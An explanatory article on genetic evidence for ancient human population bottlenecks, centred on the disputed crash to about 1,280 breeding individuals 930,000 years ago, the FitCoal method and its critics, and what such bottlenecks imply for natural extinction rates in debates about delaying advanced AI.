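# Ancient human population bottlenecks, natural extinction rates and the question of delaying AI

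## How genes record population size, and what an extinction rate is

Geneticists have found signs in the DNA of living people that human ancestors passed through several bottlenecks, periods when the breeding population was much smaller than before and after. The most dramatic claim is that only about 1,280 breeding individuals remained around 900,000 years ago. A better-known claim is that the Toba volcano, in what is now Indonesia, caused a bottleneck when it erupted 74,000 years ago.

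Ancient population bottlenecks are also used in arguments about delaying advanced AI. Waiting to build it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, and the bottlenecks look like evidence that those dangers are large. Whether they are good evidence depends on how close human ancestors came to dying out, and on the yearly probability of extinction that this implies.

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases threatened our distant ancestors as they threaten us. Ancient DNA carries no information about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, because these did not exist then. Some people hope advanced AI could postpone the ordinary deaths of people now alive. Those deaths are a possible harm of delaying AI, but they are not an extinction risk.

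### Census size and effective size

DNA gives a population's effective size, usually written Ne, rather than its census size, which is the number of individuals alive. Ne is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same genetic drift as the real one. Genetic drift is change in how common gene variants are due to chance alone. It happens because each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's gene copies. When the sample is small, variants disappear quickly.

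The usual measure of genetic variation is heterozygosity, roughly the chance that two copies of a gene drawn from the population differ. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, state that genetic drift reduces heterozygosity by a fraction 1/(2Ne) per generation, where Ne is the effective population size. The loss per generation is 0.005% at an effective size of 10,000 and 0.5% at 100.

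Effective size (Ne) is usually well below census size (N), largely because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. If V is the variance in the number of offspring, Ne is about (4N − 2)/(2 + V). In the idealised population V is about 2, so Ne almost equals N. If V is 10, Ne is about a third of N. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives an example of ten parents who leave 75 offspring in total. If five parents leave ten each and the other five leave five each, the effective size is 10.1. If three leave 25 each and the other seven leave none, it is 3.1. A lopsided sex ratio also lowers effective size. For example, 99 females and one male have an effective size of about 4.

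Mating between relatives lowers it too. The two gene copies that a child of cousins inherits may both come from a single copy in a great-grandparent, so the population loses variation faster than one of the same size that mates at random.

Changes in population size over time also affect the effective size. Over several generations, the effective size is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each, or the number of generations divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those sizes. If a population numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 for one, the reciprocals add up to 9/10,000 + 1/100 = 0.0109, and the effective size is 10/0.0109, or about 917. The ordinary average is 9,010. The one small generation cuts the effective size by more than nine tenths, so a low effective size over a long period is compatible with a population that was large nearly all the time.

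Allendorf and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 species in which the median ratio of effective to census size was about 0.3, excluding marine fishes. For marine fishes, it was below 0.0003. Any estimate of the number of living individuals based on effective size therefore depends heavily on the assumed ratio.

Under the erosion formula, a population that falls to two individuals for one generation still keeps 75% of its heterozygosity. One that falls to 100 for one generation loses only half a percent. A population that stays at 100 for 100 generations loses 39%, as does one that stays at 1,000 for 1,000 generations, because the loss reflects the length of a bottleneck divided by the population's size. A brief fall to near extinction can therefore reduce heterozygosity less than a long and fairly safe period at a few thousand.

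The number of distinct variants is more sensitive to short crashes than heterozygosity is. Two individuals can carry at most four versions of a gene, however many the population had before. Allendorf and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put fruit fly populations through either a brief, intense bottleneck or a long, mild one, both designed to give an effective size of 100 over 57 generations. Heterozygosity fell by similar amounts, but the flies from the intense bottleneck kept fewer variants. Rare variants are lost first in a crash. New mutations slowly replace them, so this trace also fades after a very long time.

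### Coalescence

Geneticists learn about the past from present-day DNA by tracing its ancestry. They follow two copies of the same stretch of DNA back through parents, grandparents and earlier ancestors until both lines meet at a single ancestral copy, an event called coalescence.

An idealised population of N people has 2N copies of each gene, because everyone has two. Any two copies therefore have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. If they do not, the same chance applies one generation further back. On average, two copies trace back to a shared ancestral copy 2N generations ago. For a population of 10,000, that is 20,000 generations, or half a million years at 25 years per generation.

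*A practical introduction to sequentially Markovian coalescent methods for estimating demographic history* (Mather, Traves and Ho, 2019) compares people from a small, isolated village with people picked at random from the whole world. The villagers probably share a recent ancestor, while the people picked at random probably do not. Over 1,000 generations back, about 5% of pairs of lineages reach a common ancestor in a population of 10,000, compared with 39% in a population of 1,000. Geneticists identify bottlenecks by looking for periods in which many lineages reach common ancestors within a short time, as happens when a population is small.

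Researchers use mutations to estimate how long ago two copies of a gene shared an ancestor. If the copies separated T generations ago and the mutation rate per DNA letter per generation is μ, the fraction of letters at which they differ should be about 2μT. Every estimated date and population size therefore depends on a mutation rate, and dates in years also depend on a generation length.

The calculation estimates a rate of coalescence. The inverse of this rate measures population size only if people mated more or less at random, and a population divided into separate groups can look like one that changed in size. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, begins a checklist for readers of such studies with this point, advising them to make sure that the quantity estimated is the quantity interpreted.

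### Many genomes, or one

One family of methods compares many genomes. At each site where the sampled people differ, the researcher counts how many of the sampled chromosomes have the newer DNA letter. The site frequency spectrum shows how many variants appear on just one sampled chromosome, how many on two, and so on.

In a population of constant size, the number of variants that appear on b chromosomes in a sample is expected to be proportional to 1/b (Terhorst and Song 2015, *Fundamental limits on the accuracy of demographic inference*). In a sample of ten chromosomes, about 35% of the variable sites should have the newer letter on just one chromosome, 18% on two and 4% on nine. Departures from these proportions point to a change in population size. After rapid growth there are more rare variants than expected, because lineages stay separate for a long time and a mutation on a separate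 lineage turns up in only one person. In a bottleneck, many lineages merge at about the same time, so fewer continue further back, which changes the share of common variants. Researchers then search for a history of population sizes that reproduces the observed tally. The claimed crash to 1,280 breeding individuals came from such a search.

The other approach can work with a single person's genome. Li and Durbin (2011), in *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences*, introduced the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent, or PSMC. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Over the generations, recombination, the exchange of pieces between chromosomes when egg and sperm cells form, has cut these copies into hundreds of thousands of segments, each with its own family history and coalescence time. The denser the differences between the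 two copies of a segment, the longer ago their common ancestor generally lived.

PSMC divides the genome into bins of 100 letters and marks whether each bin contains a difference. It then runs a hidden Markov model along the genome. This is a statistical model in which an unobserved state, here the age of the common ancestor, produces the observations. The mutation rate determines how often a bin of a given age should contain a difference, and the recombination rate determines how often the age should change from one bin to the next. The fitted model shows what share of the genome coalesced in each slice of time, and the inverse of the coalescence rate gives the effective size through time.

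In Li and Durbin's simulations, the population-size curve was accurate between about 20,000 and 3 million years ago. Too few DNA segments have a common ancestor outside that period for the estimate to be reliable.

### What the methods miss

Short population crashes are the most troublesome gap in the genetic record. Li and Durbin simulated an instant, lasting drop 100,000 years ago, from a population of 12,000 to 1,200, and PSMC spread the drop over several tens of thousands of years. Suppose a population of 10,000 falls to 100 for only five generations and then recovers. About 2.5% of pairs of lineages would meet in a common ancestor during the crash, as many as would ordinarily do so in 500 generations. If PSMC spread this crash over tens of thousands of years, it would look like a shallow dip.

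A severe bottleneck also hides whatever came before it. Once all the sampled lineages have met in one ancestor, older events leave no trace in the sample. Terhorst and Song proved that, for populations that have been through a bottleneck, the worst-case error of any method that uses only the site frequency spectrum shrinks no faster than 1/log(s), where s is the number of independent variable sites. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of sites, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. Sequencing more people does not help if the number of sites stays the same.

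The genomes of living people contain no trace of people who left no living descendants, because DNA is inherited only from ancestors. If nine out of ten human groups at some date eventually died out, a geneticist using these genomes would reconstruct only the tenth and infer a small population, even if the other nine had flourished for another 100,000 years. Fossils, tools and ancient DNA could reveal the lost groups. But Gutenkunst notes that ancient human samples come overwhelmingly from recent times and from outside Africa, where conditions preserve DNA better, which leaves the place and period of human origins mostly unsampled.

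Natural selection can also make a past population look smaller than it was. It removes harmful mutations along with the neutral DNA next to them, which reduces genetic variation much as a small population would.

The two approaches give conflicting histories for real human populations. Beichman, Phung and Lohmueller (2017), in *Comparison of Single Genome and Allele Frequency Data Reveals Discordant Demographic Histories*, compared histories inferred from one to four genomes with histories inferred from the site frequency spectrum. When they simulated DNA under human histories inferred with MSMC, an extension of PSMC to several genomes, the simulated DNA differed from real human data in important ways. Mather and colleagues note that the mismatch seems to get worse as MSMC uses more genomes, so more data may not fix it. Gutenkunst sensibly recommends treating a good fit to the data that produced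 a model as weak evidence, and checking whether the model also predicts some feature of the data that it was not fitted to.

### Ten thousand ancestors?

Textbooks often give the long-term effective size of the human population (Ne) as roughly 10,000. In a population of steady size with a low mutation rate (μ), heterozygosity, the fraction of letters that differ between a person's two genome copies, is about 4Neμ. Li and Durbin report about 1.01 differences per 1,000 letters for a Yoruba man from West Africa and assume a mutation rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation. Dividing 0.00101 by four times that rate gives an effective size of about 10,100. *Distortion of genealogical properties when the sample is very large* (2013) uses a nearly identical figure, 10,085, for its model of a constant population.

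The estimate depends on the mutation rate. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, use a rate half as high and a diversity of 0.8 per 1,000 letters, which is close to the average across 26 present-day populations. Those numbers imply an effective size of 16,000, so "roughly 10,000" is best read as between 10,000 and 20,000.

The effective population size estimated from human DNA is a kind of harmonic average over hundreds of thousands of years, weighted towards the periods when numbers were lowest, rather than a head count. More than eight billion people are alive today, but their DNA has only about as much variation as an idealised population of ten or twenty thousand would hold, because the growth is too recent for new mutations to have caught up. The ratio of effective to census size is typically about 0.3, so even a population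 of constant size with an effective size of 10,000 would have numbered about 33,000. Fluctuations in numbers make the usual census size higher still, and groups that left no living descendants would add to the total.

A lineage can persist for a very long time at an effective size of 10,000, so that long-term size is not a sign that humans spent the Stone Age close to extinction.

### From bottlenecks to extinction rates

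An extinction rate is the probability per year that a species dies out, given that it has survived so far. If the rate stays constant, the probability of surviving a given time is exp(−rate × time), where exp is the exponential function. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this formula for humanity, on the grounds that a constant risk approximates the fossil record of many kinds of organism well. If the rate varies, the same formula holds with the average rate over the period.

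At an extinction rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − exp(−0.001), almost exactly 1 in 1,000. For small rates, multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives nearly the same result. At higher rates this shortcut overstates the danger, because a species can only die out once. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, for example, comes to 9.5% per century instead of 10%. Even a small rate makes extinction likely over a long enough period. At 1 in 100,000 per year, a species has only a 13.5% chance of lasting 200,000 years, which is why the length of time humans have already survived limits how high the natural rate can plausibly be.

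Estimating an extinction rate from a bottleneck requires knowing how often populations fall that far and what fraction of those falls end in extinction. If one such fall came every million years and a tenth of them were fatal, the extinction rate from this source would be 1 in 10 million per year, or 1 in 100,000 per century. Genetic data can help estimate the frequency but are much less useful for estimating the fraction, because living people descend only from lineages that survived. The cause of the bottleneck also matters. If the population shrank because the climate slowly dried out its habitat, the bottleneck provides little evidence about sudden catastrophes. If a small group split off from a large population that carried on elsewhere, the species may have been in no danger.

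### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up the longer that condition lasts. A step risk, which many writers now call a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another.

*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses asteroids as its example of a state risk. If no one tries to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The total risk from a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so whether there is reason to hurry or delay it depends on what people would do with the time.

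Natural risks are typically state risks, but so are some human-made ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats nuclear war as a state risk because its probability accumulates with every year that the weapons exist. It treats the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly every field, as a transition risk because the danger is concentrated in the period during and just after the AI's arrival.

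Delaying advanced AI adds years of state risk. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, a ten-year delay adds about 1 in 10,000. Delay may also lower the transition risk, if researchers use those years to make the technology safer. However, the added state risk counts against delay only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that an AI with the right goals could build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes, or help people settle beyond the Earth. If it could not, those dangers would be just as large after its arrival, and delay would not add to them.

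## The proposed collapse 930,000 years ago

The figure of 1,280 breeding individuals comes from one analysis of the DNA of living people. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, studied the genomes of 3,154 people from 10 African and 40 non-African populations. They concluded that the ancestral human population shrank by 98.7% about 930,000 years ago, stayed very small for about 117,000 years and came close to extinction.

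These ancestors belonged to an earlier kind of human, since our species, *Homo sapiens*, did not appear until roughly 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. They were probably also the ancestors of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, two human groups that later died out.

### How FitCoal works

Hu and colleagues wrote a program called FitCoal, short for "fast infinitesimal time coalescent process". It uses the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many sampled chromosomes carry each variant, and searches for the population history whose expected spectrum best matches the observed one.

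To calculate a spectrum, FitCoal divides the past into very short intervals, such as a month or a year, and treats the population size as constant within each. It starts from the present-day sample and works backwards, updating the probability of each possible number of remaining lineages. If there are k lineages, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each with the usual 1/(2N) chance of merging per generation. The first merger among four lineages therefore takes about 9,000 generations on average in a population of 27,000, but about 430 in a population of 1,280.

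These probabilities give the expected length of each kind of branch in the family tree of the sample. A mutation on a branch that leads to three of the sampled chromosomes appears on exactly those three, so the total length of all such branches determines how many variants should appear on exactly three chromosomes. Hu and colleagues say earlier formulas for the spectrum lose accuracy because small numerical errors build up, and that FitCoal avoids this.

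FitCoal starts with a constant population and finds the size that makes the observed spectrum most likely. It then allows the size to change once, then twice, and so on until it finds the best model. Each change can be an instant jump or a gradual exponential rise or fall. FitCoal scores each model by its composite likelihood, which treats variable sites as independent, although neighbouring sites share much of their history.

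Natural selection can distort the spectrum, so the researchers used only non-coding DNA from outside the sex chromosomes. They also dropped the most common new variants, because a beneficial mutation can carry neighbouring variants to high frequency. Their simulations suggested that FitCoal still works when part of the spectrum is missing.

The researchers tested FitCoal on six invented population histories, with 200 simulated datasets for each. The median estimate was almost identical to the true history in every case, and the estimates varied less than those from PSMC (the single-genome method) and two other programs. These results show that FitCoal can work well when the true history is one of those six.

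### The size and length of the crash

FitCoal returned a severe bottleneck for all ten African populations. The estimates were:

| | Average | Range across the ten populations |
|---|---|---|
| Start (years ago) | 930,000 | 854,000–1,042,000 |
| End (years ago) | 813,000 | 772,000–864,000 |
| Effective size before | 98,130 | 58,600–135,000 |
| Effective size during | 1,280 | 770–2,030 |

The population then grew about twentyfold, to an effective size of around 27,000.

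Hu and colleagues use "breeding individuals" to mean effective population size, so 1,280 is not a head count. If the ratio of effective to census size was typical, about 0.3, some 4,300 people would have been alive at any one time. Hu and colleagues compare the effective size to that of endangered mammals and add that the true number may have been lower if the population was divided into groups.

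The proposed bottleneck lasted 117,000 years, or nearly 4,900 generations at 24 years each. Two lineages that were still separate at its recent end would have had an 85% chance of merging within it, compared with 9% if the population had stayed at 27,000. Hu and colleagues estimate that the bottleneck reduced humanity's present genetic diversity by about 66%. They leave open where these people lived and how a population could stay so small for so long.

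None of the 40 non-African populations directly showed the crash. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the later migration out of Africa, which was itself a bottleneck. Many non-African lineages merged during that migration, so fewer remain to carry information about earlier events. The researchers tested this explanation by simulating a non-African population that had been through both bottlenecks, and FitCoal did not detect the older one.

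They then held the recent part of each non-African history fixed and re-estimated the older part. This time, all 19 non-African populations in one of their two datasets showed a crash to about 1,450, between 921,000 and 785,000 years ago.

### Cold, drought and missing fossils

Hu and colleagues propose that a changing climate caused the collapse. Between about 1.25 million and 700,000 years ago, ice ages became longer and more severe. The sea surface was colder around 900,000 years ago than at any other time in that period. The researchers also point to signs of a long drought and widespread changes in the animals of Africa and Eurasia. They suggest that the control of fire may have helped the population to recover. There is evidence of controlled fire in Israel from about 790,000 years ago.

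The agreement in dates depends on the mutation rate, which Hu and colleagues assume to be 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA letter per generation. If the true rate were 10% higher, the same genetic data would put the crash between about 845,000 and 739,000 years ago, beginning well after the coldest period.

The paper's other supporting evidence is a shortage of human fossils from between 950,000 and 650,000 years ago, since a very small population would leave few. It lists only a few specimens from Africa, including skull fragments from Gombore in Ethiopia and remains from Tighenif in Algeria.

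But the fossil gap lasts 300,000 years, much longer than the proposed bottleneck, and more than half of it falls after the population had supposedly grown twentyfold. Something other than a tiny population must explain the shortage of fossils in those later years, perhaps poor preservation or too little searching, and the same cause could explain the earlier shortage too.

Hu and colleagues also mention that two chromosomes that are separate in other apes fused into one in human ancestors, and they cite estimates that this happened between 900,000 and 740,000 years ago. They suggest that the bottleneck may mark the origin of a new species, the common ancestor of modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans. A fused chromosome can spread by chance more easily in a small group. However, that group could have been one of many, so the fusion is weak evidence that the total human population was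 small.

### A mild decline can look like a crash

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) raised the first detailed statistical objection in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* ("kya" means thousand years ago). They asked whether a history without a severe crash could produce the same spectrum.

They first calculated the spectrum that Hu and colleagues' history should produce. They then used another program, mushi, to look for a history that would reproduce this spectrum without large, sudden changes in population size. Mushi returned a history with only a mild decline, whose spectrum was very similar to that of the severe crash.

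Next, Deng and colleagues simulated 216 copies of a stretch of 100 million DNA letters under the mild history, to imitate the data from the Yoruba of Nigeria that Hu and colleagues had used. They ran three programs on this test case. Relate and MSMC2, which use the sequence of differences along the genome, produced histories roughly like the true one. FitCoal produced a sharp, severe crash that was not in the simulated history. Deng and colleagues had given FitCoal the exact spectrum expected under the mild history, so chance variation in the simulated data could not have caused the error.

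Part of the reason is that very little of a sample's family tree reaches back that far. At an effective size of 27,000, a sample of 200 chromosomes would have on average only three or four lineages left at any one place in the genome by 813,000 years ago. Sampling thousands more people would hardly change that number. The spectrum contains some information about how many of these lineages merged, but much less about how quickly. For example, two lineages would have the same 85% chance of merging over 117,000 years at an effective size of 1,280 as over about 457,000 years at 5,000.

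This is a practical example of the limit that Terhorst and Song had proved for all methods that use only the spectrum. Deng and colleagues add that when the observed spectrum does not quite match any history the model allows, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated history.

Hu and colleagues had run a similar check. They simulated a slow decline beginning 1.5 million years ago, and FitCoal's output did not resemble the history it had inferred from real human data. They took this as support for a sudden drop, but the test rules out only the decline they simulated. Deng and colleagues found another decline from which FitCoal wrongly infers a crash.

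Deng and colleagues also object that the original study gave no measure of statistical uncertainty for the bottleneck. Hu and colleagues give standard errors, such as 1,280 ± 131, but these appear to describe how much the estimates differ between the ten African populations. Those populations had largely the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. If the method gets the shared part of their history wrong, it will probably make a similar mistake in all ten, and the estimates will agree closely despite being wrong.

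The test by Deng and colleagues shows that FitCoal can report a crash when there was none. This removes most of the reason for believing that one happened 930,000 years ago, though it does not prove that there was no crash.

### Why only in African genomes?

Deng and colleagues also find it odd that the crash appeared in African genomes but not in non-African ones. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and even the most distantly related African groups separated less than 400,000 years ago. Everyone alive today therefore descends from the same population of 900,000 years ago, and a crash in that population would be part of everyone's ancestry.

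I would be too quick, though, to treat the missing signal as a contradiction.

 

A real crash could be visible in African genomes but hidden in non-African ones, because the migration out of Africa removed so many old lineages. Hu and colleagues ran simulations that support this explanation. They also point to a mismatch in FitCoal's estimates of effective population size just after the proposed crash, which are about 27,000 from African genomes and about 20,000 from non-African ones, although both describe the same ancestors. Simulations with a hidden crash produced a similar mismatch.

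Their second analysis of the non-African genomes is weaker support because it used the same program and the same kind of tally. If FitCoal can make a mild decline look like a crash in African populations, it can probably do the same for non-African ones.

### Which history fits the real data better?

Deng and colleagues built their mild history to match the spectrum of Hu and colleagues' model rather than that of real people. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, used the real data and found that the model with the severe bottleneck fits worse than a model without it. Both models assume a single, randomly mating population, so the result does not depend on a more complicated account of human origins. Gutenkunst, summarising the dispute in August 2026, describes the alternatives as simpler and fitting substantially better.

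This goes further than the result from Deng and colleagues. Two histories that fit the data equally well can't be told apart, but a better fit for the history without a crash is evidence against the crash, provided the programs calculate the expected spectra accurately.

A reply from the FitCoal team mainly addresses that accuracy. *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares FitCoal and mushi with a benchmark spectrum obtained from ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and differed by at most one generation in the rest. Mushi's estimates were off by about two orders of magnitude. FitCoal was also about 10,000 times faster.

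Zhou and colleagues then simulated genomes from a population that had been through the severe bottleneck. FitCoal recovered the bottleneck, but mushi did not. Zhou and colleagues also report no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred from African and non-African populations.

The reply makes a good case that FitCoal calculates spectra accurately. The test by Deng and colleagues relied on giving FitCoal an exact spectrum for the mild history, so if that spectrum contained an error, FitCoal may have been fitting the error. But a method that infers a near-extinction because of a small numerical error would be hard to trust with real genomes, whose spectra are also affected by sequencing errors, selection and chance.

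The simulations of a real crash show that FitCoal finds a severe bottleneck when one occurred, but the critics' main objection is that it also finds severe bottlenecks that never happened, which these simulations don't test. It is also unsurprising that mushi missed the crash if Zhou and colleagues used settings like those of Deng and colleagues, who had deliberately set it to avoid sudden changes.

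Omarjee, Lambert and Achaz ran a further test of FitCoal in 2026. Gutenkunst reports that the program performed well overall in their simulations but could infer ancient bottlenecks that had not occurred. This fits both sides' results, since the program can be accurate in general and still be unreliable about ancient bottlenecks.

### Evidence from other methods

The site frequency spectrum ignores where variants lie along the genome. Methods that use this information give a partly independent check on the crash.

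*Accelerated Bayesian inference of population size history from recombining sequence data* (Terhorst, 2025) introduced phlash, a method that draws many possible population histories, favouring those that explain the data well, and averages them. The spread of these histories shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single best-fitting curve cannot do. In simulations, phlash tended to have lower error than FitCoal and several other programs.

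Gutenkunst notes that phlash combines three kinds of evidence: the site frequency spectrum, when lineages merged, and how quickly the association between variants weakens with distance along a chromosome. Its results for human genomes gave little support to a dramatic ancient bottleneck. This is probably the best piece of evidence against the crash, because phlash uses the spectrum together with information that FitCoal leaves out.

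The older method, PSMC, does show a decline. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reports PSMC results for 14 genomes from Khoisan, Yoruba, European and Asian people. In all four groups, effective population size fell between 2 million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. The study assumed a mutation rate about twice as high as Hu and colleagues did. Under their assumptions, the low point would be about a million years ago, close to the proposed crash.

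PSMC spreads sudden events over long periods, so, as Hu and colleagues argue, a gradual decline in its output could hide a sharp drop. Their simulations confirm that PSMC and two other methods underestimate the severity of such a crash. But the methods still showed a deeper decline in genomes simulated with the crash than they show in real human genomes. If the crash had happened as described, the decline in real genomes should have looked deeper too.

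Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to their simulations, which used a single population and a uniform recombination rate, while real humans lived in partly separate groups and have recombination rates that vary along the genome. This is plausible, but it means that population structure noticeably affected the genetic record, and FitCoal's model assumes there was no such structure.

Population structure can look like a change in population size. When people live in separate groups, lineages in different groups cannot merge until someone migrates or the groups join. Mergers are then rare, so methods that assume random mating give a large population estimate. When the groups mix more freely, mergers become more common and the estimate falls. Some of the apparent fall from 98,000 could therefore reflect a change in how groups were connected, even if the number of people hardly changed.

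Hu and colleagues simulated several kinds of gene flow between populations, including populations that have left no known remains, and FitCoal did not infer a false crash in any of them. Zhou and colleagues defend the result against another specific scenario of ancient structure. These tests cover only a few of the many possible population structures. Gutenkunst argues that structure and interbreeding were common enough in early human history that it is risky to start by assuming a single randomly mating population. Cousins and colleagues, for example, found that a model with two ancestral groups that split and later rejoined fits human genomes better than a model with one continuous population.

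### People in other places

Ashton and Stringer (2023) raise an archaeological objection in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary published alongside the original study. Fossils and archaeological sites from this period are scarce, and researchers cannot recover ancient DNA from them, so it is difficult to tell how the cold affected human populations or how widespread any disaster could have been.

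Even so, people lived in several parts of the world at the time. Hu and colleagues mention human fossils from Gran Dolina in Spain and *Homo erectus* fossils from East Asia, as well as the African specimens. Ashton and Stringer, quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, conclude that whatever caused the bottleneck had limited effects on other human populations, "or any effects were short-lived".

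Stringer made a similar point about the climate in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. If the cooling had been severe for humans everywhere, he would expect a clearer gap in the fossil record everywhere. The article adds that the estimated population is so small that it is uncertain how humans could have survived.

These objections are compatible with a crash among our own ancestors. Hu and colleagues do not claim that all humans nearly died out, and they think East Asian *Homo erectus* probably contributed nothing to modern people. But the fossils weaken the idea of a worldwide catastrophe. If climate almost destroyed one human population while others survived elsewhere, the risk to humans as a whole was much lower than the risk to that population.

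Separate evidence suggests that cold drove people out of some regions. Margari and colleagues argued in 2023 that extreme cooling about 1.1 million years ago left Europe without people. Muttoni and Kent (2024), in *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa*, compare genetic evidence for a bottleneck 900,000 years ago with evidence from the ages of human sites in Eurasia for one 1.1 million years ago. They suggest that the dates differ largely because of biases in the dating of the Eurasian sites. If so, the two bottlenecks could be the same event.

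Muttoni and Kent also discuss migration as a way for humans to escape extinction. Their account makes a climate-driven decline around 900,000 years ago more plausible, but it does not test how far the population fell. The ages of archaeological sites can show that people were absent from a region, but not whether the effective population elsewhere was 1,280 or 10,000.

### What is left of the claim

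A decline in effective size around a million years ago remains plausible, and geneticists had proposed one before FitCoal existed. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) describes a model in which the effective size falls from 100,000 to 10,000. The researchers chose those two sizes in advance and used the ages of common ancestors at different places in the genome to estimate when the fall happened.

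At a constant effective size of 10,000, a sample of 60 gene copies would have a 98% chance of sharing an ancestor within the last 2 million years, compared with 0.4% at 100,000. In the real data, 19% of the genome regions had a common ancestor older than 2 million years, which is consistent with a fall in population about 980,000 years ago. The starting size and date are close to those of Hu and colleagues, but the estimated population after the fall is almost eight times larger. This model also assumes random mating, so a change in population structure could look like a change in size.

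The evidence for the much deeper fall to 1,280 comes almost entirely from FitCoal. Other researchers' tests have shown that the program can produce false population crashes, and a method that uses more of the genome gives this crash little support. The fossil gap and the cold period are consistent with a moderate decline as well as a small population. A severe bottleneck is still possible, but the evidence makes it unlikely.

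Public accounts vary in how much of this doubt they mention. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' announcement of July 2026 presents the bottleneck as shown by computation and fossils. Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago* states the near-extinction as fact in its headline. IFLScience's *Did humans almost go extinct 900000 years ago* calls the 2023 study controversial.

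Even if the crash was real, it would not show that 98.7% of humans died in a disaster, because groups that left no living descendants are missing from the genetic record. A population with a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction each year would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 117,000 years, so a long bottleneck would not imply a high extinction rate.

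## Bottlenecks in one branch of humanity: 1.5 million years ago, the exit from Africa, and the fall in male lineages

Even a real bottleneck need not have endangered humanity, because it may have affected only one of several groups of people. Geneticists have found at least three bottlenecks that were probably limited in this way. One happened about 1.5 million years ago, in one of two populations from which everyone alive today descends. Another accompanied the migration out of Africa roughly 60,000 years ago. The most recent, 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, shows up in the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to their sons, but not in the DNA that only mothers pass on.

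### How separation mimics a change in size

PSMC, the single-genome method, can falsely indicate a change in population size when a population was divided into separate groups. Cousins and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that for any history in which a randomly mating population changes in size, there is a history of separate groups of constant size in which pairs of lineages merge at the same rate at every date. More data on these rates therefore can't show which history is true.

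Suppose a population with an effective size of 16,000 splits into two groups of 16,000 each 1.5 million years ago. The groups stay apart until 290,000 years ago, when they combine into one population of 16,000 that takes 80% of its ancestry from one group and 20% from the other. If we trace two of today's lineages back to that date, the chance that both came from the same group is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The other 32% of pairs are in different groups and cannot merge until we trace them back another 1.2 million years, to before the split. Just before the groups combined, lineages therefore merge only 68% as often as in a single population of 16,000, so PSMC would estimate a population of about 23,500.

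The error grows further back in time, because pairs in the same group keep merging and drop out of the count while the separated pairs remain. Just after the original split, the apparent size is about 44,000. A geneticist who assumed random mating would infer a long decline from 44,000 to 16,000, although neither group ever changed in size. Cousins and colleagues found that PSMC produced a false peak in population size when they simulated a similar history with a 30% contribution from the second group.

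### How cobraa tells the two apart

Cousins and colleagues found the missing information in the order of DNA segments along the genome. Suppose a person's two lineages at one segment were in different groups, so they could meet only before the groups split. If recombination happened in one of these lineages while the groups were apart, the neighbouring segment's lineage was in the same group, so it too could meet the other lineage only before the split. In a randomly mating population, they could have met at any time. Separation therefore makes very old segments more likely to be next to each other, even when the overall merger rates are identical.

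Their program, cobraa ("coalescence-based reconstruction of ancestral admixture"), uses this pattern. It assumes that an ancestral population split into two groups, A and B, which did not interbreed until they mixed in a single event. For a given pair of dates for the split and the mixing, it estimates the share of ancestry from B, the size of B, and the size of A through time. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of dates and keep the pair that makes the data most likely.

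PSMC is the special case of cobraa in which B contributes nothing. A more flexible model will usually fit a little better even if its extra assumptions are false, so the researchers compared the two models on simulated data. Cobraa fitted clearly better than PSMC when the simulation had two separate groups, but hardly any better when it had random mating. Cobraa could detect contributions from B as small as about 5%, though it underestimated large ones.

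The cobraa method also does not find two ancestral groups in every species. It found little sign of them in the parti-coloured bat. In the eastern lowland gorilla, it dated the split to about 150,000 years ago, which matches an earlier estimate of when eastern and western gorillas separated. The result for a chimpanzee was less convincing, because the best-fitting mixing date and ancestry share were both at the edge of the range the researchers allowed.

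### The bottleneck 1.5 million years ago

Cousins and colleagues ran cobraa on 26 genomes, each from a different present-day population. In the best-fitting history, A and B split about 1.5 million years ago and mixed about 290,000 years ago, around the time *Homo sapiens* appeared. People today get about 79% of their ancestry from A and 21% from B. The University of Cambridge describes B's contribution as up to ten times the Neanderthal share in people of non-African descent. A second collection of genomes gave very similar results, and the two-group model fit better even for the San of southern Africa, whose ancestry is the most distinct of any living people.

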